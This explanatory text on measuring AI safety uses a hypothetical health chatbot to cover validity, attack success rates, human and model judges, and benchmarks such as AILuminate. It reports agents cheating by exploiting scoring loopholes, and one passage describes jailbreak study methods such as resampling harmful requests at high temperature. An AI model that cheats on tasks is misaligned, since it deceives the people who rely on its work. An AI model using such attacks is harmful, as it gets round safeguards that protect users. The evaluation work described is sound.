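Content validity depends on whether the definition includes the important parts of the concept and whether the instrument follows the definition. The company could ask emergency doctors who had no part in writing the definition to pick out dangerous conversations. If they kept choosing ones that the definition excludes, the company would need to change it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a similar check when they asked a doctor about 15 answers whose scoring was in dispute. The doctor's view of the right urgency fell within the test's accepted range for only six of them.

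Test questions can fail this check too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines ten prompts that an earlier study used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Only one clearly asked for something forbidden, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence of weak safeguards, but answering a permitted question is not a safeguard failure.

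Content validity also covers how a score combines its parts. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests. A single tendency to refuse was a poor explanation of which requests each model refused. A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted the results better, so two AI models with the same score may have different weaknesses. The health company would have the same problem if it averaged missed emergencies with wrong doses.

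A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing. To check this, the company could have a second group of clinicians apply the definition by a different procedure, such as interviewing patients about what they understood. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, the measures of failure on emergency cases did not agree in a check of this kind. The failure rate was 17% when the models had to answer the original exam-style questions with a letter, 50% when they answered patients' messages freely, and 21% when they had to answer the same messages with a letter. The format may have changed both the models' advice and the way it was scored, and the study could not fully separate the two.

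Disagreement between benchmarks is less worrying when they have different purposes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three benchmarks for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, ranked the same 18 models differently. One tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, another whether it resists instructions hidden in its data, and the third whether it carries out harmful tasks. All three may be sound, but a buyer can't treat the score on any one of them as a measure of overall safety.

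A measure has predictive validity if it can forecast related events outside the test. To check this, the company could follow up consenting patients with similar symptoms and record when they reached a clinician. The measure would have failed if patients whose conversations the nurses had marked as harmful reached one no later than the others. Few developers have evidence of this kind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that scoring schemes rarely specify which real-world quantity they approximate, and that 68% of the benchmarks surveyed test only single exchanges.

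Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring. If the company rewards its engineers for reducing the rate of delayed care, they could bring it to zero by making the chatbot send everybody to hospital. To guard against this, the company should also measure how often the chatbot sends people with minor complaints to hospital. If the first rate falls only because the second rises, patients have gained little. A benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined had a similar weakness. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" scored 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested, because recognising safe behaviour added little to the score.

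### What an attack success rate estimates

Comparing two rates requires more than a valid measure of each. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers at Microsoft, illustrates the problem with an invented example. A team tries an old and a new jailbreak (a method of getting round a system's restrictions) on the same system. The new one succeeds 65% of the time and the old one 40%. The team wants to conclude from these attempts that the new jailbreak is better in general.

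The researchers compare this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Before calling the new treatment better, doctors need to know whether the difference would hold for patients outside the trial, and to decide whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the result would be useless no matter how many patients took part. Medical researchers are unlikely to make this mistake, but red teamers often make an equivalent one.

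An attack success rate is an estimate of some target quantity, or estimand, just as the survival rate in a trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. Three things fix the target quantity:

- The success criteria define which answers count as unwanted behaviour.
- The distribution of goals describes what attackers want from the system and how often they want each thing.
- The conditions of attack include the attacker's access, knowledge and resources, and the system's settings.

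In symbols, let *g* be a goal drawn from the distribution *D*, let *R* be the system's answer to one attempt under the conditions *C*, and let *s(R, g)* equal 1 if the answer meets the success criteria and 0 otherwise. The target quantity for a single attempt is

*α* = P(*s(R, g)* = 1).

This resembles the harm rate in use, *H*, except that attackers' goals replace patients' situations. An actual test uses a list of prompts in place of *D* and a judge in place of *s*, and both can be poor substitutes.

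Two attack success rates can therefore be compared only if their target quantities are comparable, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its target. In an earlier, more sweeping version of the argument, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) concluded that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version is more useful because it gives testers two conditions to check.

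Comparisons between types of harm often fail the condition of coherence. Suppose the health chatbot fails 8% of test questions about children and 3% of those about heart disease. The company can't conclude that the chatbot is worse at questions about children, because whoever wrote those questions may have made them harder. If both sets were random samples of patients' real questions, the comparison would be fair, since the difference would reflect how the chatbot performs in use.

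Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained the new version of a model on the test questions, its score no longer measures the same thing as the old version's. A judge may also make different errors on different systems, so that two equally vulnerable systems get different scores. Sometimes a fair comparison needs different procedures. To compare its Spanish and English conversations, the health company needs to use the same definition of delayed care for both, but the Spanish conversations require Spanish-speaking nurses and instructions that cover how Spanish speakers describe symptoms.

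### One try against the best of many

The number of attempts is part of the target quantity, and it can change the result dramatically. Some researchers count an attack as successful if a single answer is harmful, and others if at least one of many answers is. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries on the same system is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

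| Chance per try | At least one success in 20 tries | At least one success in 392 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 32% |
| 1% | 18% | 98% |
| 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a published study, which reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2, against 31% for an established method. But for each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a program to select the most harmful one. The established method had one answer per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that these figures cannot show which method is more effective.

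To measure the effect of the settings, the Microsoft researchers repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 answers to each request under every setting. In the larger of the two chat models they tested, the success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings and rose only at the highest temperatures. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words.) But the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as the answers became more random.

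The explanation lies in how the chances of success are spread across requests. If a system always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest, its success rate is 5% for both one try and 20 tries, because repeating a request it always refuses doesn't help. A system with a 5% chance of complying with every request has the same single-try rate but reaches 64% in 20 tries. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 towards the second pattern. They reduced the chance of success for many requests, but gave others that had almost no chance a small one, which repetition then made large. Nobody can therefore convert a published single-try rate into a rate for many tries without knowing the spread.

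The researchers then asked whether elaborate jailbreaks were better than repeating a request. They took 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, undisguised, to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, and many others were below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges, but anybody who reports the best of many tries should show that the method does better than plain repetition.

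Both ways of counting are valid. For a determined attacker who wants instructions for a weapon and can try many times, the chance of at least one success matters more. Most patients ask the health chatbot about a numb arm only once, so the company needs the single-try rate. If a test report gives a success rate without the number of tries, readers can't tell which of the two it measures.

### When a rough comparison is good enough

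Engineers may object that they have no time for this. They need to know whether this week's version is better than last week's, and an imperfect test can tell them. Wallach and colleagues reply that evaluations that "kind of work" are no longer enough now that people use these systems in so many real settings. That is a good reason for care before a release, but it doesn't show that every comparison during development needs the same care.

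Crude measurement can be enough to detect a large difference. Wan and colleagues compared two attacks, one that adds a computer-generated string to the request and another that alters the model to suppress refusals. Under all eight scoring methods, the second was far more successful, by between 58 and 91 percentage points, so any of the methods would have been good enough for choosing between the attacks. The results for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were much closer, and the choice of method changed which model looked more vulnerable. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable than Llama 3 under one method (4.4% against 1.9%) and less vulnerable under another (3.5% against 7.7%). The researcher who labelled the answers by hand found little difference between the models.

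A test also has to respond to the difference the engineer cares about. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe systems alike, so its results cannot help anyone tell the two apart. An attack with a lower success rate would be more useful if it worked mainly on unsafe systems.

Practitioners also care whether a test is valid. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people who test language-model systems for harms such as stereotyping. All 12 had decided against using at least one public test because they doubted that it measured the right thing or suited their product. One described ending up with a number and having to ask "when will this number become problematic?" The sample was small and probably skewed, but the interviewees had products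 to test and wanted numbers they could act on.

Rough comparisons are therefore good enough when both rates measure the same quantity, the difference is much larger than the likely errors, and a wrong choice is easy to reverse. Suppose the health company's engineers send the same 500 messages to two versions of the chatbot, once each, and failures fall from 60 with the old version to 15 with the new one. They can reasonably continue with the new version after checking that it hasn't started telling every patient to go to hospital. But they can't promise that the thousand harmful conversations a week will fall to 250, because nobody chose those 500 messages to match what patients ask.

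## Scoring the answers: human raters and automated judges

The health company's engineers counted 60 failures with the old version and 15 with the new one. The person or program that decided which answers were failures is called the judge. Occasional mistakes by the judge have little effect on a comparison like this one, but they can ruin an estimate of a harm that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

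### Rubrics and training

A rubric is a written set of questions that every rater works through in the same way to mark an answer. Google Research found that its early safety evaluations, which relied entirely on human raters, were slow and inconsistent because it had no standard definitions of safety. It then gave the raters guidelines based on its policies, and says this made the raters more accurate.

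The health company could turn the two indicators in its definition of delayed care into rubric questions, and have the nurse note whether the chatbot gave bad advice or left out a warning. The form also needs a "cannot tell" option, because nurses who have to choose will sometimes guess, and nobody can later separate the guesses from the judgements.

The rule for combining the answers can change the result considerably. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a collection of rated chatbot conversations, raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" was enough to label a conversation unsafe. This rule covers many kinds of harm, but mistaken "yes" answers add up across the questions. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently, would mark 28% of harmless conversations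 as unsafe (1 − 0.98^16).

The company can train the nurses by having them score a practice batch that emergency doctors have already scored, discuss the differences and then score a new one. During the real scoring, it can mix in a few conversations with known answers to catch tired or careless raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Frequent disagreement with other raters is a weaker reason to remove someone, since that person may have noticed something the others missed.

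### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of conversations to which two raters give the same mark. For a rare harm, this is nearly useless, because two nurses who marked everything harmless without reading it would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

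Suppose two nurses read the same 1,000 conversations and each marks 20 as harmful, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 98% of the conversations, but they would have agreed on about 96.1% if each had marked 20 at random. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.49, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) found values from 0.09 to 0.94 in public datasets, so the usual practice of treating raters' labels as the truth is much safer for some tasks than for others. Even raters with a high kappa can be wrong, since nurses who trained together may overlook the same symptom.

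### What disagreement can reveal

Most rating exercises use three to five raters per item, too few to show whether a disagreement follows a pattern. In the main part of the DICES dataset, 123 US-based raters each scored all 350 conversations. After 19 raters were removed, each conversation had 104 ratings. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". These figures can't be used to estimate how common unsafe conversations are in ordinary use, because the people talking to the chatbot were trying to provoke it.

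Google's safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. Careless mistakes by individuals would mostly cancel out among 104 people, so the crowd must have been applying a more lenient standard. The experts write the guidelines for raters, and may have been enforcing rules that mattered little to other people.

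Ratings also differed between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 36% of the White raters and 70% of the Black raters called the conversation unsafe. An all-White panel would therefore probably have scored it differently from an all-Black panel. With only 25 White and 23 Black raters, some gaps of this size would appear by chance among 350 conversations, but the history of lynching is an obvious explanation for this one.

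Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India, Homan and colleagues found that race or ethnicity had no clear effect alone but mattered more in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely.

Some disagreement is error, and the health company can estimate how much by having each nurse re-rate a few conversations some weeks later. If nurses disagree with their own earlier ratings as often as with one another's, the rubric is probably unclear or the work careless. If each nurse is consistent but they still disagree with one another, the company should ask why. A Spanish-speaking nurse may recognise a description of chest pain that a colleague reading a translation takes for indigestion, and a majority vote would discard her better-informed rating. Emergency doctors can settle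 whether a symptom is urgent, but patients are better placed to say how they would understand "keep an eye on it".

### More conversations or more raters

Money spent on rating one conversation again can't be spent on a first rating of another. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, used simulation to find the best way to divide a budget between more conversations and more ratings of each. The researchers started with real collections of ratings, including DICES, and generated ratings for a pool of people and two imaginary AI models. One model's ratings matched the people's, and the other's matched them with added errors. The researchers then checked whether a statistical test could detect that the first model was better, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings.

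The best division depended on the measure of success. One measure, accuracy, compares only the most common label for each item. Another, total variation, compares the full spread of ratings, so that a conversation on which people split 60 to 40 counts differently from one on which they split 95 to 5. For a fairly large difference between the models, the smallest budgets that worked were:

| Collection | Comparing the most common label | Comparing the full spread |
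|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| D3code (offensive language, 21 countries) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Using three to five raters per item is often a poor compromise between these two strategies. It cuts the number of items to between a third and a fifth, yet gives only a crude picture of the spread of opinion. If 60% of people would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of three random raters will call it safe 35% of the time. With five raters the figure is 32%, and with eleven it is still 25%. *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty's (2026) account of the study, concludes that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough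 if they are divided between items and raters in a way that suits the measure.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier simulations treated every rating as independent, although a strict rater is strict on every item. For social media comments that the same raters had scored in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to compare models by the most common label from 500 to 2,500. In DICES, that comparison took 5,000 ratings once raters' habits were accounted for. Comparing the spread of ratings still took only 1,000, with 100 raters per item. When the difference between the models was smaller, comparing the spread took 2,500 ratings, and even 50,000 were too few to compare the most common label.

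The figure of 1,000 therefore applies when two systems differ substantially and the assessor compares the full spread of opinion, but not when the assessor is estimating a harm rate. A thousand ratings at 100 per item cover ten conversations, and if one conversation in a thousand is harmful, there is a 99% chance that none of the ten will be. Even when the goal is to rank systems, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each item once gave more stable results than rating half as many items twice. The health company should have one nurse read each conversation in a large random sample, and send those she flags or can't decide about to a panel. It could use a separate, smaller set with many raters to study how groups differ.

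### Safe for one user, dangerous for another

Raters also need to know whom the advice is for. Suppose a user with a fever of 38.5°C asks the chatbot what to do, and it recommends rest, fluids and a doctor's appointment if the fever lasts three days. That is reasonable advice for a healthy 30-year-old, but in someone having chemotherapy, the same fever may be the first sign of an infection that can kill within hours.

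Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much scores change when the judge knows about the user. They used Reddit posts to produce 48 questions about health and money that anybody might ask. Professionals in the two fields invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, with details such as income, illness and social support. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing these profiles. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular profile.

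The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user. When the judge had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the score for the same answers fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4, while the score for financial advice hardly changed. For users of low vulnerability, the scores stayed between 5 and 6.

Real users often mention their circumstances, so the researchers also added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new answers. To choose the facts, they asked professionals which mattered most for safe advice and asked regular chatbot users which they would be most likely to mention. The two lists largely overlapped. With these facts included, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4, but remained about a point below those for a generic user.

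The exact scores may be unreliable because nobody checked o3's scores against those of experts. Kempermann and colleagues explain that validation would have required experts with extensive training in applying the scale. A model that reads a long list of misfortunes may lower its score even when the advice is sound. They take the similar pattern across three chatbots and two subjects as some evidence that o3 is reliable, but o3 scored all the answers and could have made the same mistake each time. The basic point doesn't depend on the exact scores, since nobody can tell whether waiting three days is safe without knowing who is waiting.

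The health company's nurses should therefore see any relevant facts the patient has given, including in earlier conversations. Where a crucial fact is missing, they should record whether the chatbot asked for it. If a patient hasn't mentioned having chemotherapy, the chatbot can't be expected to take it into account, but it can ask about serious illness before recommending a three-day wait.

### Models as judges

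A language model can read a million conversations a week, which is too many for nurses. The company gives the model the rubric and a conversation, and the model returns a score. Sensitivity and specificity describe how accurate the model is. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones it passes.

To measure them, the company needs conversations that both the nurses and the model have scored. The nurses must not see the model's mark first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether products recommended by a model existed in a catalogue. Its form for human labellers displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper concedes pulls people towards that verdict. The harmless conversations should come from ordinary use. Those from a red-team exercise include many near misses, so the judge would probably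 raise more false alarms on them than it does in practice.

In recent tests, the quality of these judges varied greatly with the task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, measured against labels for 164 pairs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two models mark answers to mathematics and biology questions, and summarised the models' performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 on this scale, and one whose marks are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The results ranged from 0.09 to 0.67.

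Poor judging can reverse a comparison. In Fiedler's biology test, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind and the other's put it 11.5 behind. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, warn that models' tendency to rate their own output more highly can also distort comparisons. None of these tests concerned medical safety, so the health company has to measure its own judge's error rates.

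### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the company's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Of the week's million conversations, 1,000 are harmful, and the judge flags 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. That makes 10,890 flags, or about 1.09% of all conversations, and only about 8% of the flags are correct. If the company reported the flagged rate as its harm rate, the figure would be nearly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

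The same judge would do very well on a red-team exercise in which 30% of the conversations were harmful. It would flag 27.7% of all the conversations, and 97% of those flags would be correct. When harm is rare, there are so many harmless conversations that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are real cases.

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. With *H* for the true harm rate, *f* for the flagged rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity,

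*f* = *Se* × *H* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *H*).

The first term counts the correct flags and the second the false alarms. Solving for *H* gives

*H* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating a disease's prevalence from a screening test. With the company's figures, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%, the true rate.

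In practice, the company has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The table shows what happens to the result if it gets one of them slightly wrong while the flagged rate stays at 1.089%:

| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% (both correct) | 0.10% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.66% |
| 90% | 98.9% | −0.01% |

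An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity barely changes the estimate, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity either doubles it or makes it negative, which is impossible for a real rate. When *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the correction to a film catalogue, its estimate of specificity rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

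The correction works much better for common outcomes. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. The uncorrected confidence intervals almost never contained the true rate. The corrected intervals, which also account for uncertainty about the judge, contained it about 95% of the time.

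However, human labels often give a more precise estimate when used directly than when used to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges of which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Using the labels directly was more precise for all seven, although correcting the judge was more precise on an easier benchmark. For the health company, their variance formula implies that correcting the judge would take more than twelve times as many nurse-labelled conversations to reach the same precision as having the nurses estimate the rate from a random sample.

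The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every system it scores. In Fiedler's biology test, the judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33.0 or 21.8 points behind, which was further from the truth than before the correction. Another method, which adjusts each model's score using human labels for its own answers, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but exaggerated its lead. The health company should therefore check the judge again whenever it changes the chatbot, and do so separately in English and Spanish.

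Nurses make errors too. If they wrongly flag one harmless conversation in a thousand, they will report a harm rate of about 0.2% when the true rate is 0.1%. Sending every flagged conversation to a panel removes most of these false alarms and takes little extra work, because few conversations are flagged.

A model judge can still help by directing the nurses to the conversations most likely to be harmful. If they read a random 1,000 of the week's 10,890 flagged conversations, they should find about 83 harmful ones, or 8.3%. Multiplying this by the flagged rate of 1.089% gives 0.09%, the share of all conversations that are both flagged and harmful, without any estimate of specificity. The 100 harmful conversations that the judge missed are harder to count because they are among the 989,110 it passed. The nurses would have to read about 10,000 of those to expect to find one.

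## Building and using fixed tests and standard benchmarks

The health company's engineers change the chatbot often, and the nurses can't read 10,000 conversations after every change. Running a benchmark takes much less work. The engineers send each version the same prompts, score the answers by the same rule and compare the totals. To build a benchmark, the company has to choose the harms, write prompts for each, decide which prompts to keep secret, pick a judge and turn the judge's decisions into a grade. AILuminate, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a good example because MLCommons explains how it made these choices.

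### How AILuminate produces a grade

The benchmark's technical paper, *AILuminate*, lists twelve hazard categories. Five concern crime and weapons: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons. The other seven are hate, defamation, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, privacy, intellectual property, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

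MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. Developers can practise on 12,000 public prompts, while the official test uses another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that each test in version 1.1 consists of one prompt and one scored response. The benchmark therefore leaves out hazards such as bias, which may appear only over a longer exchange.

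MLCommons uses a combination of safety-evaluation models, which it tuned, to check whether each response violates the benchmark's written standard. It then compares the chatbot's violation rate with a reference system's. The last column below shows what each grade would mean over 12,000 prompts if the reference system violated the standard 2% of the time, a figure invented for illustration.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 |
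|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 361 to 720 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference rate | Under 120 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | Under 12 |

A "Good" chatbot is thus about as safe as the reference system, whatever that system's violation rate. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference, the same answers could earn a lower grade. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, and applying it requires an extremely accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 200, a chatbot that never broke the standard would still be recorded as having 60 violations, five times the limit. False alarms matter less for the other grades because they also raise the reference system's count.

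MLCommons itself points out other weaknesses. Its prompts are clear-cut so that the answers are easy to assess, and they are not real users' messages, although research and industry experience informed them. The results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and with errors in the automatic scoring. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* also acknowledges the limits of its main suppliers' machine translations, and describes a project in which Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, wrote Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. The health company should likewise have Spanish speakers write its Spanish prompts.

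The health company needs its own test in any case. Health is only one of four subjects in one of AILuminate's twelve categories, and its prompts are designed to draw out bad behaviour. A good grade would reveal little about whether the chatbot recognises a stroke when a man writes that he slept badly on his arm.

### What a fixed test is good for

A fixed test keeps the same prompts and scoring, so another team can repeat it, and a developer can compare this month's version with last year's. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company builds fixed tests from failures it has found and runs them on successive models to see whether an old problem has returned. The health company can do the same with its red team's discoveries. It can add the message about the numb arm to the test permanently, and if a later version fails, the engineers will know within the hour. Most of the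 work is in writing the prompts and checking the judge, so each further run takes little effort.

A shared test also lets outsiders compare products from different companies. In early December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of 17 benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat, for example by exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. The rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were 50.9% and 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

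Differences this large are useful to a buyer even if the test is fairly crude, but the models rank differently on different hazards. Attackers who hid instructions in material the agent reads compromised two of Google's Gemini 4 models within 15 tries only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, the lowest rates of any models tested. Gray Swan controls its own findings and pays for its public evaluations itself, but it has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. This has not obviously helped Nvidia's models, one of which was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, at 94.3%.

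Gray Swan argues that even small cheating rates matter because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. At 0.8% per chance, an agent with 100 independent chances would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once. Gray Swan also argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes asking what a safety test measured and which claims that measurement supports. The tracker measured cheating in 25 scenarios, so the claim about higher stakes is a plausible prediction that needs its own evidence.

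A second benchmark of cheating, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives quite different figures. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. On Gray Swan's test, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok on both tests, but its rates of 4.1% and 11% each apply only to one set of tasks and one definition of cheating.

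### The developer interface and the public product

Testers usually send prompts through an application programming interface (API) because this makes large tests easy to automate and repeat. But the API may bypass parts of the public product, an objection Anthropic raised after an election test run before the American midterms of November 2026.

In the test, seven chatbots and search tools answered real voters' questions. NPR reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could make a voter miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. In one case, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by post in Michigan that were later than the real ones. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors.

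A product could answer such questions better than its API because it might search the web, carry special instructions for elections or direct people to an official site. Anthropic gave a reason for such additions in 2024, when a similar test of five models found that more than half of the answers were inaccurate. It said it did not train its model often enough to provide current information about particular elections, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). Testers who use the API may therefore miss the part of the product that supplies the current deadline.

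But a product could also do worse than the API. A researcher at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told NPR that chatbots "pull from whatever they can find online", and campaigns now write material for them to find. So an API test doesn't necessarily overstate the product's errors. Finding out requires putting the same questions to both the API and the product, as the nonprofit behind the 2026 test did for Claude.

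Testing a whole product introduces more sources of variation than testing the model alone, as Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The health company could run its full test through the API every week and, before each release, have staff type 100 of the messages into the app on an ordinary phone. If the app fails on many messages that the API version passes, or the reverse, the weekly test is not a reliable measure of the app.

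The choice of questions and scoring can matter even more than the interface. In the 2026 election test, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. The startup Forum AI tested eight chatbots before the same election and found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. The errors included attributing words to candidates and officials who never said them.

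### Prompts unlike real use

A benchmark gives the failure rate for its own mixture of prompts. Let *q(x)* be the share of test prompts that describe a situation of type *x*, and let *h(x)* again be the probability of harm in that situation. The benchmark then estimates

*B* = Σ *q(x)* *h(x)*,

whereas the harm rate in use, *H*, depends on *p(x)*, the share of real conversations. If all the failures occur in situations that the test leaves out, *B* is zero however large *H* is. An English-only test, for instance, would miss the 600 harmful conversations a week in Spanish.

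Kaur measured how far two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur turned each text into a list of numbers in two ways, one based on its words and one on a neural network's representation of its meaning, and calculated how similar the texts were. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was less than a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055.

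Some of this gap is unavoidable, since harmful requests will resemble one another more than they resemble questions about recipes and homework. Kaur also warns that ordinary queries are not attacks. A benchmark of attacks could be far from everyday use and still close to what real attackers write, which is what its designers want. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The finding is therefore a strong objection to using HarmBench to predict what happens when a million patients ask for advice, but a weak one to using it to test a filter against weapons requests.

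If the company knows roughly how often patients write about each kind of symptom, it can correct for a test that includes them in different proportions. Suppose its test has 100 messages describing urgent symptoms, of which the chatbot fails five, and 100 describing minor ones, of which it fails none. The raw failure rate is 2.5%. If urgent symptoms come up in 2% of real conversations, the weighted rate is 0.02 × 5%, or 0.1%. This works only if the messages in each group resemble what patients with those symptoms write. Samples of real traffic are the best source of such messages.

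### Saturation and leakage

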